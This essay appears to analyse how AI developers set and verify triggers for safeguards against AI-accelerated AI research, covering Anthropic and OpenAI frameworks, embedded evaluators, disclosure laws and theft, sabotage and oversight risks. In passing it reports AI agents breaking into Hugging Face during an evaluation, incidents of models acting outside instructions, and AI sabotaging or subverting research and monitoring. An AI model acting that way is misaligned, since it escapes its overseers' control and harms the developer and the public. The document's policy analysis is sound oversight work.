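Repeating the tests may also not be enough to reproduce the decision. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. An outsider could get the same scores and come to the opposite conclusion. This problem grows as tests become too easy. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated.

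Once tests stop being informative, a reviewer has to examine the company's reasoning instead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the February report, but also draws on evidence from METR's previous review of another Anthropic report. That evidence included five passages missing from the earlier report's public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access is useful, but outsiders who lack it cannot repeat the review. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the updated one anticipated.

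### Records of use

A trigger based on use requires records that only the company has, such as logs of what agents did, staffing figures and the allocation of computing power. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen metrics of research automation and its effects, and rate how sensitive each would be to disclose. The table gives their ratings, and its middle column is a judgement about what an outsider would have to do to check each metric.

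| Metric | How an outsider could check it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Rerun the tests | Low |
| People, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | Run a separate experiment, at considerable cost | Low to moderate |
| Share of staged sabotage that monitoring catches | Attack the monitoring from inside the company | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Rerun the tests | Low to moderate |
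| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Compare training records with scores | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Run the survey independently | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Interview staff and read decision records | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Inspect time-tracking data | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Recheck a random sample | Moderate to high |
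| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Search the logs for missed incidents | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Check staff records, or estimate numbers from public profiles | Moderate to high |
| Computing power by activity | Audit usage records, or estimate from spending | High |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Audit the accounts | Moderate |
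| Actions AI may take without human approval | Compare the written rules with the logs | Moderate to high |

Spending, headcount and computing power are the easiest to audit. Companies already record them for taxes, payroll and planning, so a false figure would conflict with other documents. METR also lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders tested the company's monitoring systems from the inside and found new vulnerabilities.

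For other metrics, outsiders rely much more on the developer's word. If a survey asks how much AI contributed to the decision to launch a training run, researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A list of an agent's permissions is easy to inspect, but staff may grant exceptions freely or approve whatever the agent proposes.

The figures that are easiest to audit are the least informative about acceleration. Computing's share of spending can rise because AI has replaced people's work, because chips have become more expensive, or because the company has started a larger training run. An auditor could confirm the figure to the dollar without learning which explanation is right. Data on how researchers spend their time is more informative, but collecting it requires software that watches their screens, which they may reasonably object to.

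A developer can also change a measure of use by relabelling the work. Suppose a laboratory devotes 30% of its research computing power to internal agents, including 12 percentage points for agents that write tests or prepare training data. If it reclassifies the test-writing agents as "evaluation" and the data-preparation agents as "post-training", the reported share falls to 18% although the work is the same. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that software could sort the jobs into categories. An auditor would then have to check both the software and a sample of the jobs.

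Anthropic's rules for internal models allow something similar. Its Risk Reports must cover, at a minimum, any unreleased model that it is deploying for large-scale, "fully autonomous" research. A model that does nearly all the research while a person occasionally approves a step is not automatically included, even though it may speed up the work almost as much.

Limiting use differs from relabelling it because less use means less acceleration. But limiting use is deceptive if a company cuts back during the weeks when someone is measuring and then resumes. Outsiders could detect this from records for the whole period, but not from a single figure for one date.

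Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies might also understate automation because they fear government intervention. They recommend that outside organisations corroborate the figures or collect them under a standard procedure, and that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly of industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets and help governments follow the trend, but they could not show whether one company had crossed its threshold, because a sharp rise at one laboratory might not be noticeable in them.

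### The pace, as seen from outside

Outsiders can verify measures of pace most easily. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that companies' own thresholds often depend on internal tests that third parties can't verify. Its calculation for Claude Mythos Preview, however, required only scores and dates that Anthropic had published.

A developer can still influence the dates. Suppose a company waits a while between finishing a model and releasing it. An outsider who uses release dates then measures

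pace = gain in score / (time between completion dates + increase in the wait)

If every model waits four months before release, the measured pace is correct, but outsiders learn of it four months late. If the wait grows from one model to the next, the measured pace is too low. Mythos Preview came out 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5, a pace 2.66 times the baseline. If Anthropic had released it 45 days later, the ratio would have fallen just below 2.

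A company can't hide an acceleration for long by delaying a release, because the next model will seem to arrive unusually soon unless the company delays that one even longer. Delays also have innocent causes, such as safety testing. Anthropic's recent pause in general releases will lower its apparent pace, whatever the reason for the pause.

The more serious gap is that a company might stop releasing its best models and use them to speed up its own research. Its public scores could stay flat while this happened, and only an evaluator with inside access, as METR had at Anthropic, would notice.

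Outsiders also can't tell from scores why progress is faster. They would need to know about training compute, which many leading companies stopped disclosing in 2024. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Outsiders can't confirm or refute that from scores alone.

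A forecast is the hardest kind of trigger to check from outside. An outsider would need the company's internal predictions and its plans for future models, and even then could show only that the forecast was unreasonable or that the company did not believe it. Anthropic's November declaration has the advantage of appearing in a stock-market prospectus, where investors can sue over misleading statements.

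### When Anthropic has to let someone check

Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that "we conclude" crosses the AI R&D threshold.

The rule is circular because Anthropic's own conclusion determines whether anyone has to check that conclusion. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that it has crossed the threshold, the result is at worst an unnecessary review. But if it wrongly concludes that it has not, the rule requires no review, however much of the report Anthropic has redacted. The second mistake is more dangerous, and it is the one an outside review would be most useful for catching.

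In the August report, Anthropic found no threshold crossing, but METR thought one was plausible. The rule did not require METR's review, so under the rule alone this disagreement might never have become public.

The November declaration may not bring the rule into force. The definition of "highly capable" refers to a single model, and Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.2 was negative. If the company crossed the AI R&D threshold because of its overall pace and its expectations for future models, it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable. That reading would defeat the rule's purpose, and the policy also says the threshold is meant to reflect the definition of highly capable models. The next Risk Report should settle the question. Anthropic published the last one on 14 August and promises one every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

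The condition about redactions depends less on one person's judgement. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in governing Anthropic, can each declare a report significantly redacted. At least 200 employees receive the full version and can object if they think the public one leaves out too much. But the definition of a redaction covers only what Anthropic removes from a report, not evidence that never went into it, and an outside reader would have no way of noticing that such evidence was missing.

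A required review would also come rather late. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The reviewer can therefore comment only after they have made their decision, unless Anthropic has asked for feedback on a draft. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

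The policy allows several other routes to outside scrutiny:

- Anthropic can arrange a review voluntarily, as it has done for the February and August reports.
- Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of a whole report or a section of it. Anthropic must then arrange one, though it may be private.
- Anthropic usually seeks feedback on drafts from trusted outsiders, who don't have to publish anything.
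- About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This review doesn't cover whether its conclusions about risk were right.

The trust's power to request a review is the best remedy for the circularity, because it doesn't depend on what management concludes about the threshold. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewers. But it had not requested a review of the August report when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, in his newsletter thezvi. He thought the trust should request one next time. Anthropic could remove the circularity altogether by requiring a review whenever it can't confidently rule out that the threshold has been crossed.

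### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match him. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to measure acceleration in the same way at both companies.

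Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe its terms. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe the terms for Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

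| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether it would detect this |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
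| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's access is suited to questions about acceleration. To judge why progress has sped up, an evaluator needs information about Anthropic's computing power and training, which Anthropic considers too commercially sensitive to publish. METR was able to examine such data in the autumn and publish its conclusions, which is how the public learned of the 1.9-fold pace.

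So far, no equivalent outside check has been announced for OpenAI's figures on how much AI speeds up research. The four assessments described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* instead cover how models behave or how well OpenAI monitors and tests them. METR, for instance, will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

The restrictions would also make such a check difficult. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Anthropic based its index of research automation partly on Slack messages, so outsiders without Slack access could not build a similar index at OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless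 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Employees may be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which carries a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Staff are the most likely to know if a usage figure leaves out half the agents, so their silence would make every measure of use less reliable.

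The evaluator's independence matters too. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. An organisation with a financial interest in Anthropic may not conduct a review that Anthropic's policy requires, so Accenture would be a doubtful choice for that role.

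Access could extend beyond these two companies. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. A similar study of acceleration could use the same method at all four companies.

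### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53, as quoted by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, requires a large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This requirement doesn't by itself show outsiders how much of the research is done by AI or how fast the work is going.

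The law's definition of catastrophic risk also fits research automation poorly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* explains that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both refer to risks of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Faster research doesn't directly cause such harm, so a company could argue that doubling its pace of research is not a catastrophic risk until a resulting model is dangerous. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

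OpenAI's governance framework covers internal models only where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI also has procedures for reporting critical safety incidents to the authorities, but a gradual doubling of research speed isn't an incident, and there may be no particular day on which to report it.

The same document has no threshold for the pace of research. It is also OpenAI's public summary of the safety and security framework it maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act separately requires some disclosure of training compute, which could help outsiders judge whether larger training runs explain faster progress, if they can see the figures.

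SB 53 could have more effect through its requirement that companies follow the frameworks they publish under it. If a company included a measurable research-automation threshold in its framework, the state could enforce that threshold. But OpenAI keeps its thresholds for faster research in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would break the law by ignoring its own rule on external review.

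The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators are part of its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. An assessor could find those controls adequate without considering whether the company had crossed a research-automation threshold.

Litigation might reveal more than any of these commitments. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court can order a company to produce internal records, including ones an evaluator would not be allowed to publish. But because the suit is about models acting outside their instructions, it might never involve records of how much AI has sped up OpenAI's research.

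## Which trigger fits which danger

A trigger that outsiders can easily check is of little use if it goes off at the wrong time for the danger it is meant for. There are reasonable arguments both for acting on potential acceleration and for waiting until research has visibly sped up. Someone could accept most of both arguments by applying them to different dangers.

### The case for acting on potential

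The argument for using potential acceleration has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Safeguards take months to build.
2. A model has the ability to speed up research before anyone uses it for research.
3. Use of the model can rise quickly or pass out of the developer's hands.
4. A developer can estimate the model's potential well enough to act on the estimate.
5. Therefore, a developer should strengthen its safeguards once the estimated potential reaches the threshold, without waiting for research to speed up.

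One safeguard Anthropic plans for its AI R&D threshold gives some idea of how long safeguards take to build. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It began with only moderate confidence that it would succeed, because this was a research problem. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October, seven and a half months after setting it.

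But Anthropic started this work without a trigger. It set a target date and finished five weeks before it declared the threshold met. Google DeepMind also applies some safeguards before its models reach critical levels, as Flynn and colleagues explain. If developers build safeguards on a schedule, a late trigger does less damage. The counterargument is that a company will do this only for safeguards it is willing to pay for anyway. Security against a leading state costs far more than a red-teaming system and slows down everyday work, so few companies would build it without a finding that their models require it.

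A model's ability to speed up research may be incomplete when training ends. If acceleration comes mostly from systems built around a model, as Google expects, part of the potential appears only as people use the model, and an early test would miss it. Defenders of potential as the trigger can answer that the estimate should allow for this, perhaps by assuming that staff have three months to build tools. That makes the estimate harder, but a model still has to be able to speed up research before it does so.

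The developer also has considerable control over use, which weakens the claim that use can rise quickly. OpenAI stopped much of its internal use in 2026, and Anthropic has promised its 14-day waiting period. The Straits Times reports that Amodei considers even a limited delay enough to prevent a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period far too short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and the level of capability that worries him. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add only 84 days. A company may also abandon a voluntary limit if its competitors are close behind, and limits on the developer's staff don't restrain someone who steals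 the model.

The weakest premise is that developers can estimate potential acceleration well enough. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, although METR agreed with the finding. In 2024 Anthropic also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its tests because, according to its changelog, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer it needed.

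A rough estimate can still justify a moderate safeguard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives an example from May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed and released the model with stronger protections. Stopping all development on the same evidence would have been much harder to defend.

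### The case for waiting for observation

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Faster research does harm only through the actual pace of progress or through people's actual reliance on AI.
2. Estimates of potential acceleration are unreliable.
3. False alarms are costly, and they make developers less willing to comply with their own frameworks.
4. A developer that observes an acceleration still has time to act.
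5. Therefore, a developer should wait until it observes an acceleration before it strengthens its safeguards.

Harm comes through what people and models actually do, but this may happen outside the developer's laboratory. If a rival steals the model and doubles its own pace of research, the developer sees no change in its own work. The developer therefore has no reason to wait for acceleration in its own laboratory before applying safeguards against theft. A defender of observation can reply that theft is a special case and needs its own safeguards. That seems right, but it means giving up the idea that one trigger fits every danger.

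The claim about harm may also be too narrow. Chan, Winter and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could severely erode the checks on power within and between states and companies. The ability to accelerate research might cause some of this erosion even if unused, because a government could give in to a company that was able to pull far ahead of everyone else.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an observed threshold partly on the grounds that nobody can yet model how automated research would lead to harm, since nothing like it has happened before. But measurements of acceleration aren't very reliable either, as the wide range of METR's estimates for Anthropic shows. Observation does improve with time, because each new model adds a point to the trend, whereas a test that misses some kinds of work will miss them again when the developer repeats it. The disadvantage of observation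 is a delay of several months.

Withdrawing a trigger as too cautious makes the next one easier to dismiss, and Anthropic has already had to do this. Its first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt on its own. A year later, Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the level it had chosen, should lead only to more testing and faster preparation.

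A false alarm can also cause a company to lose its lead. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company has a strong reason to avoid concluding that a threshold has been crossed if it expects to fall behind as a result.

However, alarms that come too late also lead to bad decisions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty or poorly informed responses, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions on AI development. An unnecessary outside review does less harm. Those who prefer to wait for observed acceleration can answer that the burden of unnecessary reviews adds up. Anthropic once planned a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a trained model. It changed the interval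 to six months because frequent evaluations were taking its teams' time away from more comprehensive ones and from developing better methods.

Whether a developer still has enough time after it observes an acceleration depends on what it needs to do. OpenAI took about ten weeks to rebuild the protections around its training systems. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI.

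If Lifland is right, an observed doubling would leave far too little time, and a test of potential that gave a few more months of warning would also come too late. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible, whether or not a trigger has been met. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. They disagree mostly about how much work remains. The choice between testing for potential and waiting for an observed doubling matters most for safeguards that take several months to prepare, because the extra warning can be enough to have them ready in time.

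### Stolen weights

Theft is the clearest case for using potential acceleration, because the danger depends on what the thief could do with the model. The authors of *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* make a similar assumption when they calculate the harm from misuse in cyberattacks and biology:

expected harm = exposure × number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Exposure is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, and less than 1 for a model with restricted access. It can exceed 1 if the weights are public, since people can then copy the model, train it further and remove its protections. The formula does not include how much work the developer's own staff give the model. The paper does not apply this formula to AI R&D, but a thief who steals a model to speed up research likewise depends on the model's ability and on his own chips and staff.

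Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each month of copying the invented laboratory's model, and that better security would take six months to build and would then stop them. If the laboratory starts building it in month 0, when it first has the model, the chance of a theft before the security is ready is about 11%. If it waits until month 8, when its three-month average speed passes twice the baseline, the chance is about 25%. These odds don't depend on how much the staff use the model.

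Google's current wording is therefore a poor fit for this danger, because it ties security against theft to an acceleration that has already happened. If Google is right that nobody else will put much more effort into machine-learning research, a thief would probably gain no more than Google eventually does. But the thief might adopt the model sooner, while Google's researchers were still getting used to it. Google reduces the problem by applying some security before a model reaches the level.

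An estimate of potential used to decide how well to protect a model from theft has to specify who might plausibly steal it. Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. A model could therefore need less protection if a rival state joined such a regime, even if the model's abilities and use stayed the same.

Realized acceleration also matters for theft, because faster research produces more unpublished discoveries, which a spy can steal without taking the model. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. She also reports that American models are typically six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A thief with the right secrets could close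 much of that gap without the weights, so a developer whose research has already sped up has a further reason to improve its security.

### Sabotage by AI inside the developer

A model needs more than ability to work against its developer. In its pilot study of AI agents at four companies, METR grouped its findings under "means", "motive" and "opportunity". Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, and motive is why they might try. Opportunity depends largely on what the company lets them do and how closely people watch them. A highly capable model that nobody uses has the means but very little opportunity.

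Neither potential nor realized acceleration measures the danger of sabotage well. A laboratory might have a model that can do only 20% of the research, but ten times as fast as people. The staff give it all of that work, including changes to the code that trains and tests the next model. By the earlier formula, the laboratory is 1.22 times as fast as without AI, far below a threshold of 2 on either measure. A second laboratory has a model that could do all the research ten times as fast, but does not use it. Potential acceleration is far higher in the second laboratory, but sabotage is a much more realistic danger in the first.

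Anthropic's texts show a gradual move towards this view. In 2025 it already associated its lower AI R&D threshold more with sabotage than with theft, which was one reason it decided that its security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. But the threshold depended only on a model's ability, so a model could reach it without access to anything important, and a weaker model with extensive access could stay below it.

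The current policy has a separate sabotage threshold, which takes reliance and access into account and requires only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. A model could have that much capacity long before it could replace a research staff. Anthropic now also assesses the two risks separately. In its August report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" but kept its estimate for automated R&D at "low", according to ai.rud.is.

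For this purpose, "use" has to include training and testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a model can do damage before any researcher has given it real work. A company that counted only everyday research as use would miss this risk.

A trigger based on use also doesn't have to come late. Developers can observe acceleration only after it has happened, but they decide in advance what access to give a model, so they can require monitoring, code review and access limits before connecting it to their training systems. Google DeepMind takes a similar approach for its advanced research levels, with reviews before large-scale internal deployment. Ability still matters, because a model that can't carry out unnoticed sabotage needs fewer of these measures. Anthropic accepts that an early argument for safety can rely heavily on what its models can't do.

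### Society's time to prepare

Governments, schools and defenders against cyberattacks have to adapt to the models that actually appear. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI, which took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If AI progress doubles in speed, the drafters of a law that takes two years to pass have to anticipate as much progress as used to take four years.

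The actual pace is what matters here, whatever its cause. If new data centres double the pace, people have just as little time as if AI research assistants had doubled it. Anthropic's requirement that automation be a plausible cause makes sense if the concern is that AI will keep speeding up its own improvement, but it excludes cases in which society has lost just as much time. Knowing the cause still helps in judging whether the acceleration will last.

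Society is also affected by the whole industry's progress, mostly through the models that companies release. One company could double its pace and only catch up with its competitors, which would leave the best publicly available models no better than before. METR's estimate of 1.4 includes models from all developers, so it is more relevant to society than the 1.9 for Anthropic alone, although it may miss models that companies keep for internal use.

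The safeguards at Anthropic's AI R&D threshold don't fit this danger very well. A doubling of the pace can trigger them, but its main recommendations concern theft and misuse by outsiders, malicious insiders, and models with dangerous goals. Published Risk Reports can help governments understand the situation, but none of these measures gives them much more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a more suitable remedy, slowing the improvement of AI so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Anthropic later took a step of this kind when it delayed its next training run.

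The actual pace is the right thing to worry about, but waiting for it to double is risky because preparation can take years. That is a reason to forecast the pace, as Anthropic did in November. A forecast suits society's need for time to prepare better than an estimate of what an unused model could do, because it accounts for whether the company will use the model.

### When overseers lose track of the research

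People can lose their understanding of AI research even if the research doesn't speed up. Suppose a laboratory runs 200 experiments a month. At first its staff run 180 and AI agents run 20. Two years later the monthly total is the same, but the agents run 180, so the staff know only a tenth of the experiments from their own work. They can review the rest, but a reviewer who reads a summary may miss a problem that would have been obvious to someone running the experiment.

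Anthropic's acceleration clause gives no warning of this, because since July it has excluded cases in which automation only keeps progress from slowing.

The most useful quantity here is the share of the work that AI does without a person understanding and checking it. Potential acceleration doesn't measure this, because a model that nobody uses doesn't make research harder to follow. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D in August 2026 comes much closer to measuring it, but doesn't show how carefully people supervised that work. Even a small share can matter a great deal, for example if AI does only 5% of the work but that 5% includes all the tests of whether the next model is safe.

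One objection is that AI can help people keep track of research. Agents can summarise experiments, search logs and find errors that a tired reviewer would miss, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that automation can speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. This help is valuable, but people then depend on AI for part of their understanding of AI, and they have to consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

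Some safeguards can begin before AI does a large share of the research work. According to Mathur, Anthropic now assesses whether significant algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before including them in training. A company can do this for every important change, regardless of how much faster research has become. It will need more reviewers as AI proposes more changes, so it could use AI's share of the work to decide how many to assign.

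### A trigger for each safeguard

A framework could therefore choose between potential and realized acceleration separately for each safeguard, according to the danger that the safeguard reduces.

| Danger | Suitable safeguard | Trigger that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Stronger security | What the model would allow a plausible thief to do |
| Sabotage by AI inside the developer | Monitoring, code review and limits on access | The decision to rely on a sufficiently capable model or give it sensitive access |
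| Too little time for society to prepare | Slower development and earlier warning to governments | The actual or expected pace of progress across the industry |
| Overseers losing track of research | Human review and well-kept records | The share of important work that AI does without adequate human checking |

Developers already reason this way to some extent. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic calls the conditions in its table of safeguards capability thresholds, but the column listing them is headed "Capability or usage threshold". The conditions for chemical and biological weapons concern only capability, while the one for sabotage also depends on use. For AI R&D, either a capability or a faster pace of progress is enough, and both trigger the same safeguards.

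That last arrangement is the hardest to justify. Suppose Anthropic has models that could double a thief's pace of research but can't replace Anthropic's whole research staff. Its own staff hardly use them, and it doesn't expect that to change much. Neither clause of the threshold applies, so nothing calls for the stronger security recommended at that threshold, even though theft would be just as dangerous as if the staff used the models every day. If the policy tied security to what a thief could do, Anthropic could protect the weights without first deciding whether its own research had sped up.

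Amodei's proposals also combine different kinds of rule. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a possible system of checkpoints in which a model that reaches a defined level of capability needs evidence of specific safety properties before it can advance or be deployed. He separately recommends waiting periods that limit the use of new models in AI research. The two rules are compatible because a checkpoint can stop a dangerous model from going into use, while a waiting period slows the feedback from one model to the next even if each model passes its checkpoint.

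Separate triggers would make a framework more complicated. A company would have to make four findings instead of one, and it could delay each by disputing the evidence. Some of the triggers would also depend on internal records that outsiders can't easily check. This is a serious drawback, and a small company might reasonably prefer one cautious threshold for everything. The extra work seems manageable for the largest developers, since they already assess misuse, sabotage and automated R&D separately.

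Many safeguards also protect against more than one danger. A central log of AI development, for instance, can help detect a thief, a model that sabotages its successor, or a research project that nobody understands. The company should build the log as soon as the trigger for any one of these dangers is met, because waiting for all the triggers would leave the log unfinished when the first danger arrived.

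## Triggers that combine capability, use and forecasts

A developer can use both ability tests and observed acceleration as evidence of a single danger. A test can come early but may miss much of what a model can do, while observed acceleration is harder to overlook but comes late. Developers have combined the two in several ways. The invented laboratory is useful for comparing these combinations because its true potential acceleration is 2.17, its flawed test gives only 1.67, and its staff hand over another ten percentage points of the possible work each month.

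### Either of two indicators

The simplest combination is a rule that applies if either a test result or the observed pace reaches the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's two-clause threshold both work this way.

Suppose the invented laboratory has to act once either its estimated potential or its three-month average speed reaches 2. With an accurate test, it acts in month 0, but with the flawed test, it acts in month 8, when its average speed passes 2. That is late, but under a rule based on the flawed test alone, the laboratory would never have acted.

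Acting when either indicator crosses its threshold catches more real crossings but causes more false alarms. If each indicator has a 30% chance of missing a real crossing and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss is 9%, but the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. In practice the benefit is probably smaller, because a company that tests carelessly may also measure its pace carelessly. Requiring both indicators would cut the chance of a false alarm to 1%, but the company would miss a real crossing 51% of the time. That might be acceptable for halting development, where a false alarm is very expensive, but hardly for ordinary security.

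The rules now in force would give the invented laboratory less warning than this example suggests, because their tests of ability are demanding. The laboratory's model can do 60% of the research, so it doesn't meet Anthropic's replacement clause, which requires that a model could replace the whole staff, and it is probably not the superhuman researcher that OpenAI describes. Even a perfectly accurate test would therefore trigger neither company's safeguards in month 0. To catch a doubling early, an either-or rule's test must measure whether the model could double the pace.

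### An early warning before the full safeguards

A developer can also divide its response into stages. Suppose the laboratory starts preparing safeguards when the estimated potential reaches 1.5 and puts them fully into effect when the observed average reaches 2. The flawed test's estimate of 1.67 is above the first threshold, so preparation starts in month 0 even though the test is wrong by almost a quarter. The full safeguards still start in month 8, but the laboratory has had eight months to build them and only has to switch them on.

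The warning works only if the test is accurate enough. If the testers had concluded that the model could do 40% of the work at five times human speed, they would have estimated a potential acceleration of 1.47, and nobody would have started preparing.

Security against theft belongs in the first stage, because the model would otherwise stay exposed to thieves until month 8. Every later model will probably pass the warning level too, so staff may come to treat the warning as a formality. The company could make this less likely by deciding in advance which safeguards a warning requires, who will build them and by when.

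Google's alert thresholds are the closest existing example, because an alert leads to a response plan and the acceleration level depends on observed use. But Google sets its alerts only slightly before its critical levels, which may leave much less than eight months between the two. OpenAI also intends its High level as a warning.

### A forecast

Only Anthropic's policy lets a forecast alone trigger action. Suppose the invented laboratory must act when it expects its speed to reach 2 within the next six months. The speed will pass 2 about a week after the end of month 6, so a laboratory that knows the model's ability and the adoption schedule will act about a week into month 1.

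A forecaster who relies on the flawed test never acts because, by the test's figures, the speed can't exceed 1.67 even if the staff give the model all the work it can do. Predicting adoption perfectly doesn't change that. A forecast based on a test has the same errors about potential as the test, so a company that has both doesn't have two independent warnings.

The exact wording of the forecast also affects the timing. If the rule refers to the average speed over the next six months instead of the highest speed, the well-informed forecaster acts only shortly before month 4. Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" doesn't specify which speed to use.

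In November, Anthropic had more evidence than a single test. According to The Indian Express, METR's report covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Anthropic could see the pace of progress from their scores before the public could. METR also found no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Since the measured pace was 1.9 times the old one, it was reasonable to expect a doubling.

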